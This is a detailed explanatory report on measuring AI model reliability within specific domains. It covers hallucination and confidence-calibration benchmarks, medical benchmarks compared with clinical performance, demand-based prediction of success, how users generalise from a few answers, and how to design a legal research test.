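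Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, ranks first on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It has 79% accuracy and a score of 67 on the index, now called the net score. The share of wrong answers can be calculated from these two figures if version 1.1 keeps the old formula. It appears to, because the equation for the hallucination rate is unchanged and the net score still runs from −100 to 100, treats abstentions as neutral, and equals zero when right and wrong answers are equally common.

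Fable 5.2 therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions (79 − 67). It failed to give a fully correct answer to 21%, so its hallucination rate is about 12 / 21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the share of wrong answers could be from 11% to 13%, and the hallucination rate from 51% to 63%. Even at 51%, Fable 5.2, which had the best net score, gave more wrong answers than abstentions and partial answers combined.

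Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon are far more cautious, with hallucination rates of 4% at some settings. Their net scores are still lower than Fable 5.2's, because a high score also requires many correct answers. Which model is better for a particular domain depends on how much harm a wrong answer does there compared with an abstention. The net score deducts one point per wrong answer in every domain, so a wrong drug dose lowers the score as much as a wrong software version number.

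Version 1.1 has the same kind of colour chart for its domains. Its domain scores are also less precise because it has half as many questions. An average domain has 500 questions, so a score like Fable 5.2's has a margin of error of about 6 points. Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between results on public and private questions for 86 models, but it compared overall scores rather than domain scores. Jackson and colleagues warned that the original version's public set of 600 questions was too small for reliable results by domain.

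Scores in science may also partly reflect a different model. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's safety system passed some flagged questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks across Artificial Analysis's benchmarks, mostly on scientific questions. The leaderboard also lists Fable 5.2 with a "default fallback", although the 8% figure, from June, may not apply to it. The score is still relevant to a laboratory that uses the model through the same system, because it would get the same mixture of answers, but it is less useful as a measure of how well Fable 5.2 itself answers biology questions.

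### Where confidence is most informative

AA-Omniscience records whether a model answers or abstains, but not how confident it is. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, collected confidence ratings from 33 models in March and April 2026. He selected 1,500 questions from MMLU, 250 from each of six subject groups, and asked each model for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. He calculated AUROC, which is 0.5 at chance and 1 when confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones.

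The table gives each group's average and the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the widest spread of any model.

| Subject group | Average AUROC, 33 models | Gemini 2.5 Pro AUROC | 95% interval | Gemini 2.5 Pro errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 0.889 | 0.794–0.960 | 17 of 165 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 0.619 | 0.484–0.788 | 11 of 172 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 0.754 | 0.623–0.893 | 15 of 150 |
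| Humanities | 0.688 | 0.623 | 0.449–0.844 | 6 of 160 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 0.485 | 0.469–0.497 | 7 of 171 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 0.573 | 0.478–0.777 | 6 of 163 |

On average, confidence was most informative in applied subjects such as law, medicine and accounting, and least informative in formal reasoning and natural science. Cacioli checked this order by redrawing the questions at random 500 times. Applied subjects came first every time, while formal reasoning was in the bottom two 93% of the time and natural science 92%. After a correction for 15 comparisons, the only statistically significant differences were the leads applied subjects had over every group except factual recall.

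Individual models follow this order only loosely. Applied subjects were among the top two groups for 21 of the 33 models, compared with an expected 11 if the order were random. Formal reasoning, natural science or both were in the bottom two for 27 models, but chance would produce about 20.

Models also differ from each other much more than the groups do. Overall AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, to 0.806 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while the best and worst groups differed by about 0.1. Switching models would usually do more to make confidence figures informative than restricting a model to applied subjects.

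Low accuracy does not explain low AUROC. Average accuracy was lowest in applied subjects, at 83%, and highest in the humanities, at 92%. A legal or medical user of these models would have seen more errors than a historian, but the models' confidence would have been a better guide to which answers were wrong. Cacioli suggests, but did not test, that a model may have a clearer internal signal when an answer depends on recalling a specific fact, whereas a chain of plausible steps in mathematics can end in a wrong answer without one.

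AUROC can improve because a model corrects its confident errors or because it becomes less confident in the errors that remain. Cacioli separated the two by comparing successive models on the same questions. Claude Opus 4.1 had confidently given wrong answers to 80 of them. Opus 4.5 corrected 35% of these and lowered its confidence by an average of 8 points on the rest. Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of the 321 confident errors that Gemma 3 27B had made, but its confidence on the rest fell by less than 3 points. AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798 for Opus and from 0.565 to 0.771 for Gemma, but only Opus 4.5 had become clearly less confident in its remaining errors.

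### When seven errors decide the result

Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC is 0.712 overall, but 0.889 in applied subjects and 0.485, slightly worse than chance, in natural science. Cacioli argues that this difference is not sampling noise, because the two 95% intervals don't overlap. But the science figure is based on seven wrong answers from a run that stopped after 981 of the 1,500 questions, and its interval is suspiciously narrow.

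These numbers would result if all seven wrong answers had the same high confidence as 159 of the 164 right ones, and the other five right answers had lower confidence. No right answer would then have higher confidence than a wrong one, and 97% of the pairs of right and wrong answers would be ties, so AUROC would be 0.97 / 2, or 0.485. Cacioli calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the model's answers at random. If all seven errors have the same high confidence, so do the errors in every resample, and AUROC can never rise above 0.5. One more wrong answer, with low confidence, would have raised AUROC to about 0.55, well outside the interval.

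Gemini 2.5 Pro is also the most extreme of 33 models. With so few errors per group, at least one model was likely to show a large spread by chance. The atlas has 198 combinations of model and subject group. The median combination has 20 errors, and 28 combinations have fewer than ten. The median width of the 95% intervals is 0.202, about twice the difference between the best and worst group averages.

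Cacioli tested whether a single model's pattern is stable by randomly dividing the questions into halves and calculating the six AUROCs on each half. A model with lasting strengths and weaknesses would have similar patterns in both, but the median correlation between the halves was only 0.157. Overall AUROC was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.868 across the models. The general order of the groups can be reliable even though the individual patterns are not, because averaging over 33 models removes much of the noise. In all 50 random splits, the average advantage of applied subjects over formal reasoning and natural science appeared in both halves.

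Per-domain AUROC can change considerably when the same model is retested. Cacioli ran GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, on the same 598 questions twice, three months apart, and 98.5% of the questions received the same mark both times. Even so, AUROC rose from 0.555 to 0.709 in natural science, where errors went from three to four, and from 0.609 to 0.757 in formal reasoning, where errors went from three to five.

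The six groups may also be the wrong way to divide the subjects. If "natural science" were a single domain for a model's confidence, models with informative confidence in chemistry should tend to have it in physics too. But Cacioli found that the correlation between two subjects averaged 0.173 whether or not they were in the same group. When he compared individual subjects instead of groups, the advantage of applied subjects over formal and scientific ones was no longer statistically significant. The result therefore holds for these six groups of MMLU questions, but might not hold if the subjects were divided differently. It also can't be used to predict results in a narrower domain such as paediatric dosing, which may resemble the rest of its group no more than it resembles mathematics.

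### A false anomaly

The first version of the atlas reported that OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B had an unusual weakness. Its confidence varied more than any other model's, yet its AUROC was only 0.530. Cacioli later found that the cause was his own parser, the program that extracts the answer and the confidence from each response. The parser looked for a number after the word "Confidence", then for any other suitable number, and recorded 50 if it found neither. It recorded this default for 980 of the model's 1,500 responses, although the model never stated a confidence of 50 itself.

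The parser invented a confidence of 50 for two-thirds of the answers. About 90% of these answers were right, almost the same share as among the others, so the parser had in effect assigned low confidence regardless of whether an answer was right. In version 2, Cacioli excluded the invented values, and the model's AUROC on the remaining 518 answers rose to 0.800, one of the highest in the atlas.

This kind of mistake can also create false differences between domains. The share of responses without a usable confidence figure ranged from 59% in natural science to 74% in factual recall, so the parser distorted some groups more than others. Excluding the invented values only partly solves this, because the remaining answers are not a random sample. Formal reasoning has only two of the remaining errors, and its 95% interval for AUROC runs from 0.128 to 0.918. Cacioli advises against interpreting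 the model's domain results at all.

Results can also change with the way an evaluator asks for confidence. On a separate set of questions, 20 of the 33 models had to decide after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Their AUROCs on that test did not correlate with their AUROCs in the atlas. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers, although its confidence percentages in the atlas had an AUROC of 0.769. The two tests differed in both questions and format, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

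### Difficulty can look like a domain difference

A model may seem overconfident in law and underconfident in history only because the law questions in the test are harder. Michael and colleagues separated difficulty from subject with LifeEval, a set of questions that ask a model to estimate a person's age at death. Each question gives the person's sex and an age the person has reached, and sets a range of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years either side of the model's estimate. The subject is always the same, but a narrower range is harder to hit. The researchers used US life tables to find the actual probability that the person died within the range, and compared it with the model's confidence.

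| Range | Average confidence | Actual probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

The eleven models were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest. Their confidence moved in the right direction, but it changed by only 46 points while the actual probability changed by 82. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people, which they call the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence responds less to difficulty than accuracy does.

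Overconfidence rose much less with difficulty in models trained to reason before answering. Michael and colleagues measured this rise as a slope, where 0 means that difficulty has no effect on overconfidence and a value near 1 means that confidence hardly changes with difficulty. The average slope was 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six ordinary chat models. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.05, and Claude Haiku 3, an older model, had a slope of almost exactly 1. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

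The other question sets fit the same pattern. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test, where average accuracy was 59%. On easier questions about science and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, were underconfident. Difficulty alone might explain both results, but without LifeEval, someone could have concluded that language models are overconfident about logic and underconfident about science.

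Any calibration figure for a domain depends partly on the difficulty of the test questions, so a model can appear overconfident on one test but not on an easier test of the same domain. For example, a model that is overconfident on difficult examination questions about doses may be much less overconfident, or even underconfident, on the routine questions that a hospital's nurses ask.

### Which differences are probably real

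Accuracy differences are easier to establish than AUROC differences because every answer counts equally toward accuracy, while AUROC depends heavily on the few wrong ones. The error counts in Cacioli's atlas make it possible to check three models.

| Model | Weakest group | Strongest group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | Formal reasoning, 47% | Humanities, 80% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | Formal reasoning, 84% | Humanities, 96% | 12 points |
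| Claude Opus 4.6 | Applied, 93% | Humanities and formal reasoning, 97% | 4 points |

The gap for GPT-5.4 is more than four times its standard error, and the gap for GPT-5.4 nano is even larger, so chance is very unlikely to explain either. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap comes from 18 errors in one group and 8 in each of the others. A gap that large could easily arise by chance when someone picks the best and worst of six groups.

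The lower average AUROC in formal reasoning and natural science is probably real for this selection of MMLU questions, and is a good reason to check confidence separately there before using one threshold for all subjects. The hard-easy effect is well supported for the models that Michael and colleagues tested, because they could calculate the true probabilities. The evidence is much weaker for claims about one model in one domain, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's uninformative confidence in science or the exact list of domain leaders in AA-Omniscience.

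Such claims are harder to test on better models, because there are fewer errors to analyse. Claude Opus 4.6 got 8 of 250 formal-reasoning questions wrong. At that rate, an evaluator would need more than 1,500 questions of the same difficulty to collect 50 errors.

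## How well general scores predict performance in a domain

One model's science result in Cacioli's atlas depended on seven wrong answers. With so little evidence from a domain, a general score calculated from thousands of answers could predict performance there better than the domain's own result.

### The case for general scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, collected published scores for more than 100 models on nine medical benchmarks and six general ones. They compared the benchmarks using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.79 between medical benchmarks and 0.73 between medical and general ones. MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical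 licensing examination, correlated more strongly, on average, with the general benchmarks (0.87) than with the other medical ones (0.81).

A broad score also has less sampling error than a domain score. Suppose a model's accuracy in a domain typically differs from its overall accuracy by 5 percentage points. A domain test with n questions and an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), which is 8.9 points for 20 questions and 5 points for 64. With fewer than 64 questions, the domain test would therefore be less accurate, on average, than the overall score as an estimate of domain accuracy. But if domains typically differ from the average by 20 points, a domain test with more than four questions is more accurate. An evaluator needs some domain results to know how large the typical difference is.

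As general models improve, they also tend to get better at specialised work. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *BRIDGE*, tested 95 models on clinical text and found that larger and newer general models mostly did better. Extra medical training often lowered scores. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.0, while a version trained further on medical material scored 20.2. Kim and Yoon likewise found no substantial advantage for medical models over general ones of similar size. Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, found that newer models were generally better at clinical reasoning. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest score, 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest, 64%.

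There are exceptions, such as Llama 4 Scout, which scored 35.1 in BRIDGE, below the 39.9 of the older Llama 3.3 70B. Still, a hospital that knows only two models' general scores should usually try the higher-scoring one first.

### Epoch AI's domain indices

A domain score can use data from a general one. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how the group derives separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

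The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. It then predicts the model's score on the benchmark:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability, and it depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty.

Epoch AI calculates its mathematics index by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and recalculating only the models' capabilities from their mathematics scores. For example, if a model has a general capability of 1, and two mathematics benchmarks have difficulties of 1 and 2 and slopes of 1, the formula predicts scores of 50% and 27%. If the model actually scores 62% and 38%, a capability of 1.5 fits best, so the model is stronger in mathematics than its general capability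 implies.

Epoch AI converts the results to a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general index of 160.

Epoch AI warns that its domain indices cannot show whether models are improving faster in mathematics than in software engineering, because it scales every domain to grow at the general pace. If it uses the same two reference models in every domain, as its description implies, GPT-5 will also have an index of 150 in mathematics, even if mathematics is one of its weaker subjects. The general and domain indices will also agree to some extent because the general index includes the mathematics and software benchmarks.

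The general index requires scores on at least four benchmarks, and a domain index requires two. Cybersecurity is an exception because the general index contains almost no benchmarks for it. Epoch AI adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and recalculates all the difficulties and slopes before deriving the cybersecurity index.

These indices help identify models with unusual strengths. A law firm or hospital would have to build its own, and that index would still measure performance only on the chosen benchmarks, which may not resemble the work. Medicine has the most evidence on whether they do.

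### From medical examinations to clinical work

Kim and Yoon also compared benchmark scores with 702 clinical evaluations of 85 models from 168 studies. MedQA was the best predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.59, well below the average of 0.79 between medical benchmarks. Kendall's tau, another measure of rank correlation, was 0.52, which means that, ignoring ties, the model with the higher MedQA score also did better on the clinical task in about 76% of pairs.

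Much of this predictive power may come from general ability. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, had a correlation of 0.54 with clinical performance, the same as scores on MedMCQA, the large set of medical questions. The correlation for HumanEval, a programming test, was 0.52.

MedQA's predictive power also depended heavily on the clinical task.

| Clinical task | Rank correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
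|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 7 |
| Long-term management | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from text | 0.28 | 13 |

The overall correlation of 0.59 could overstate or understate how well MedQA predicts performance in practice. It could be too high because many of the "clinical" evaluations were examinations. Quizzes and board examinations supplied 39% of the results, and 66% came from multiple-choice questions. MedQA's correlation was 0.76 with tasks from board examinations but 0.54 with tasks based on clinical vignettes (short case descriptions).

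The correlation could be too low because the average task compared only 3.6 models. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and chance in one small study can reverse the order of two models. Kim and Yoon also had to estimate about 40% of the benchmark scores because nobody had published them.

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues made a more direct comparison using real patient records. They took MedQA questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis and, for each question, found ten clinical notes from a large academic medical centre that listed the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan. They then tested whether models that answered the question correctly also got the matching cases right without being given answer choices.

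The table shows four of the seven models. The last column can be calculated from the other three columns because every question had the same number of cases.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | Accuracy on patient records | On cases matched to questions it got right | On cases matched to questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
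| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | about 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |

All seven models did worse on the records. GPT-4 came second on MedQA but sixth on the records, while Llama 3 went from sixth to first. The rank correlation calculated from the published accuracies is −0.04, so the benchmark gave practically no information about which model would do best. With only seven models, however, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.7, which includes Kim and Yoon's 0.59.

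Alaa and colleagues conclude that a right answer on the benchmark is weak evidence that a model will get similar real cases right. That holds for GPT-4 but not for Biomerge, which was right on 49% of the cases matched to MedQA questions it had answered correctly and on only about 19% of the others. Biomerge's overall MedQA score of 57% still greatly overstated how often it would succeed with real notes.

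The comparison has other weaknesses. GPT-4 often gave no answer on real notes, so its low score partly reflects abstention. As Alaa and colleagues acknowledge, a note and an examination question that mention the same drug may describe very different clinical problems, so the pairs may not test the same knowledge. The models are also several generations old. Evaluations on real records are still uncommon. Stanford HAI, a research institute, cites a review in which only 5% of evaluations used real patient data.

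### What 92 and 44.8 mean

BRIDGE is much larger, with 87 tasks in nine languages, which Wu and colleagues built from health records, case reports and online consultations between doctors and patients. In their paper, DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on the medical licensing examination and 44.2 on BRIDGE, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.8 on BRIDGE. Mass General Brigham's press release, *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, contrasts the 92 with the 44.8 but attributes both scores to one model, which it describes as the best.

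Wu and colleagues calculated the 44.8 by scoring each task from 0 to 100 with a measure suited to its type and averaging the results. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reported that the strongest model handled fewer than half of the clinical tasks, but the average does not measure that share. A score of 40 for a summary does not mean that 40% of summaries were acceptable, so the difference between 92 and 44.8 is not a difference in error rates.

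Scores varied widely by type of task. Without examples in the prompt, the best score was 87.6 for inference (judging whether one statement follows from another), 70.9 for classifying texts, 34.7 for summaries, and 9.9 for assigning standard medical codes. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on inference and medical codes, gpt-oss-120B on classification, and Gemma 2 27B on summaries. When Wu and colleagues added five solved examples to each prompt, 91 of the 95 models improved, and the highest overall score rose to 55.5, by Gemini 1.5 Pro. A hospital that tested models without examples would therefore have underestimated what they could do with a better prompt.

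Scores also differed between specialties. The best model scored 76.0 in neurology and 22.5 in oncology, but the two specialties had different tasks, so the gap may have little to do with knowledge of cancer. The comparison between languages was fairer because one task existed in both English and a full Russian translation. Every model did better on the English version, which is good evidence of a domain difference that would not show up in a score on an English-language examination.

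### What a perfect ranking leaves out

Even a perfect rank correlation would not be enough for a hospital to decide whether to use a model for dosing. The table shows five invented models that each answered 100 dosing questions. "Confident" means a stated confidence of at least 90%.

| Model | General accuracy | Dosing accuracy | Confident dosing answers | Wrong among them | Error rate of confident answers |
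|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 78% | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| B | 92% | 74% | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| C | 88% | 69% | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| D | 83% | 61% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| E | 75% | 50% | 25 | 4 | 16% |

The models rank in the same order by general score and by dosing score, so the rank correlation is 1. Yet the best model gets 22% of dosing questions wrong. The correlation depends only on the order, so it would still be 1 if every model's dosing accuracy fell by 30 points.

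The ranking also doesn't predict how often a model's confident answers are wrong. Model A is the most accurate, but one in five of its confident answers is wrong. Model B is slightly less accurate and abstains or expresses doubt more often, but only one in twenty of its confident answers is wrong. If nurses act on confident answers and ask a pharmacist about the rest, A causes 18 errors per 100 questions and B causes 2. Real models can differ this way too, since AA-Omniscience found only a weak link between general ability and hallucination rate.

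A general score can predict an error rate if someone has measured how the two are related. The hospital could plot the five models' dosing accuracy against their general accuracy, fit a curve, and use it to estimate a sixth model's dosing accuracy. Epoch AI's formula works similarly. But the hospital would first have to test several models on dosing questions, and the sixth might be an exception, as GPT-4 was on the patient records.

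### Predicting success from what a task demands

An evaluator can try to predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly, rather than predicting its average in a domain. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, do this by measuring what each question requires. Sixteen of their 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and areas of knowledge such as natural science. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves.

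GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on each scale, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (very high demand). Five people rated a sample using the same written instructions, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with their consensus. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that were no more demanding on any other scale.

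The resulting profiles help explain why a model can do well on one reasoning test and badly on another. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where a typical question has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, but only 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 and 5. GPQA questions require less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH set, but the model scored lower on them (59.1% compared with 61.8%) because they also require a lot of scientific knowledge.

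Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each language model. Each statistical model uses a question's ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess to predict the language model's probability of success. They tested these predictions on questions from tasks used in training, then on new tasks, and finally on new benchmarks.

| Test questions | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
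|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

A model's average accuracy is the same for every question, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The ratings predict much better, and they do so before the model has answered anything. They also worked better on new material than two alternatives based on the text of the questions. One of these, a fine-tuned Llama model, matched the ratings on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new ones.

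Predictions carried over to new benchmarks less well for reasoning models, the most capable type, than for other models. In the preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reported that AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Today's leading models are reasoning models, and few of the test questions would be very hard for them.

Accurate predictions on a new benchmark may also not carry over to a new profession. The questions ranged from date calculations, on which GPT-4o scored 98.9%, to chemistry tasks, on which it scored 27.2%. Some of the AUROC could come from predicting that the chemistry tasks are harder, which would not help a hospital separate safe dosing questions from risky ones. A small calibration error over many benchmarks can also hide larger errors that cancel out. Before relying on the predictions, the hospital would have to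 compare them with results on its own dosing questions.

Microsoft, one of the organisations behind the research, reports in its article *ADeLe* that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Zhou and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models on familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones. The 88% figure closely matches the AUROCs for familiar tasks, so it probably describes how well the predictions rank questions rather than the share of predictions that were right.

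*Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, uses ratings on 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, which makes evaluation cheaper. A hospital could similarly use the ratings to find the kinds of dosing question a model is most likely to get wrong and test those first.

### How people generalise from what they see

Most users try a model on a few questions and infer what else it can do, rather than consulting a rank correlation. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this pattern of inference the human generalization function. People's expectations determine which questions they give a model, and therefore the deployment distribution.

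A more capable model can perform worse in use if people misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may reasonably trust it with all three subjects. If the user asks the same number of questions about each, the model is right 67% of the time. The first model is right every time, because its user has learned to ask it only about arithmetic.

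To measure how people generalise, the researchers asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers used an algorithm to look for pairs that would. They collected 18,972 responses.

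They then trained software to predict these changes and used it to estimate how well several models matched people's expectations. Larger models matched them better when mistakes had minor consequences but worse when mistakes were serious, because a few good answers led people to expect too much of the largest models. When mistakes were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could therefore do worse on the questions people chose for them. This is a simulation based on survey answers about unnamed models, so it shows how the problem can arise but not how often it affects people who use current models at work.

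A later experiment found that expectations carry over even between unrelated tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who rated an AI system's reliability 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with expectations 3 to 4 points higher. At that rate, a nurse whose rating of a model rises by 30 points after it drafts some letters would expect it to be 9 to 12 points more reliable on doses. This may be consistent with the earlier survey, where people saw only one answer before revising their estimate, because a whole task gives them more reason to form an opinion of the system in general.

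*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls this kind of inference a fallacy of composition. In its example, doctors may assume that a model that detects pneumonia on chest scans is good at diagnosis in general, although it may fail on rarer diseases or on scans from other groups of patients. The inference is natural because it often works for people. A doctor who reads chest scans well has usually had broad medical training. *Belief Updating and Delegation* suggests showing users how reliable a system is in each domain, which requires testing it in each one.

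## Building a test for one domain, with legal research as the example

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested Lexis+ AI, a legal research product, on many areas of US law and found that it gave false or misleading answers to 17% of the questions. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) asked it which US states have particular rules on unemployment benefits and found that it answered 36% of the questions wrong. The tests used different questions, different definitions of an error and probably different versions of the product. Anyone who tests a system in one domain has to choose all three, preferably before seeing any of its answers.

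### Stating the intended use

The evaluator starts by writing down who will use the system, what they will ask, and what they will do with the answers. Suppose a law firm represents workers who have been refused unemployment benefits in Michigan and Indiana. Its lawyers want to ask an AI tool about benefits law and cite the statutes, regulations and court decisions it finds. They will check that each source exists but won't always have time to read it in full. Because the lawyers would catch an invented case, the test should concentrate on real cases that don't support the tool's claims about them.

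The type of user matters because lawyers and members of the public describe the same problem differently. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) points out that legal benchmarks use questions in which experts have already put the relevant facts in order and removed the irrelevant ones. About three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed each year in US state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer. When Lou and Shin added typing errors to 100 law-exam questions, the accuracy of three small, older OpenAI models generally fell, and their ranking changed. The experiment is too small to show how much worse a tool would do for the public, but it is a good reason for the firm not to offer the tool to its clients after testing it only on lawyers' questions.

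The statement of use should also specify the product's settings. Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI 24 of their questions twice, first in a survey of all the states and then for three states at a time. Half the answers changed, and accuracy was 66% in the first mode and 83% in the second. Westlaw's survey tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it. A firm that asks about two states should test the mode its lawyers will use.

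### Drawing the boundary

The boundary determines which questions and sources belong to the domain. The firm might include state statutes, regulations and court decisions on benefits, and exclude federal tax law and letters to clients. In some states, the rule on whether a claimant may look only for part-time work is in a regulation or an agency's policy, so a tool that searches only statutes can't find it. If the firm's lawyers need such rules, a missed regulation is an error, even if the developer never intended the tool to search regulations.

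Reliability can vary widely within a broad domain. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had three older models write 189 answers to 21 essay questions. A law school graduate then checked every statute and precedent (earlier court decision) in the answers, and counted a mention as hallucinated if its name, number or quoted content did not match the real source.

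| Type of authority | Mentions | Hallucinated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes | 2,575 | 381 | 14.8% |
| Precedents | 441 | 295 | 66.9% |
| Total | 3,016 | 676 | 22.4% |

Statutes made up 85% of the mentions, so a lawyer who relied on the 22% total would greatly underestimate the risk of a false precedent.

Rates also varied by subject, from 14.8% in administrative law to 41.4% in criminal procedure. Some of that variation may come from the mix of authorities, since a subject with more precedents would have a higher rate even if the models knew it equally well. Choi and colleagues don't break down the results by subject and type of authority together. OpenAI's o3 produced 80% of the hallucinated mentions, so the pooled rates mostly reflect that model.

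Performance in one legal system is a poor guide to performance in another. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents found by a search. The questions covered the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, in English, and Luxembourg's civil code, in French. With the same search method, BM25, systems built on GPT-5 and Mixtral each hallucinated at least one claim in 20.1% of their GDPR answers. On the civil code, the rate was 8.3% for GPT-5 and 41.1% for Mixtral. The law, language and questions all differed between the two tests, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the change.

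The opposite mistake is to divide the domain into groups with too few questions each. If the firm separated five topics, two states, two types of authority and three levels of lawyer, it would have 60 groups, and a 300-question test would leave five questions in each. Das and colleagues had only 13 false-premise questions, in which the user assumes something untrue about the law. The system that combined BM25 with GPT-5 made no errors on them, but when a legal expert wrote a new set of questions, it hallucinated on 31% of the false-premise questions about the GDPR and 32% of those about the civil code.

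It makes sense to test two kinds of question separately if the firm would treat the answers differently. For example, it might let lawyers rely on the tool's statutes but require them to read every precedent, so it needs a separate error rate for each and enough questions to measure both. If it would apply the same policy in Michigan and Indiana, it can pool the two states for the main result and compare them only to check for a large difference.

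### Choosing ordinary questions

The best source of questions is a record of what the intended users have asked. The firm could draw a random sample from its lawyers' past research requests, after removing clients' details. Random sampling keeps the mix of topics and difficulty close to that of real use, and it prevents the evaluator from favouring questions that suit a particular product.

Magesh and colleagues had no such record, so they assembled 202 questions of four types:

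| Type | Questions | Example of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Legal doctrines, bar exam questions |
| Specific to a jurisdiction or time | 70 | Overturned cases, disagreements between courts |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case that supports an absurd rule |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote a particular opinion |

The researchers took 40 questions unchanged from existing sources and wrote or adapted the other 162. They preregistered the study by depositing the questions publicly before running them, so they could not drop questions that the products answered well or add ones that the products answered badly. Preregistration did not make the questions representative of legal work. Nobody knows whether 11% of lawyers' questions have a false premise, as 11% of the test questions do, so the overall error rates apply to this mix of questions.

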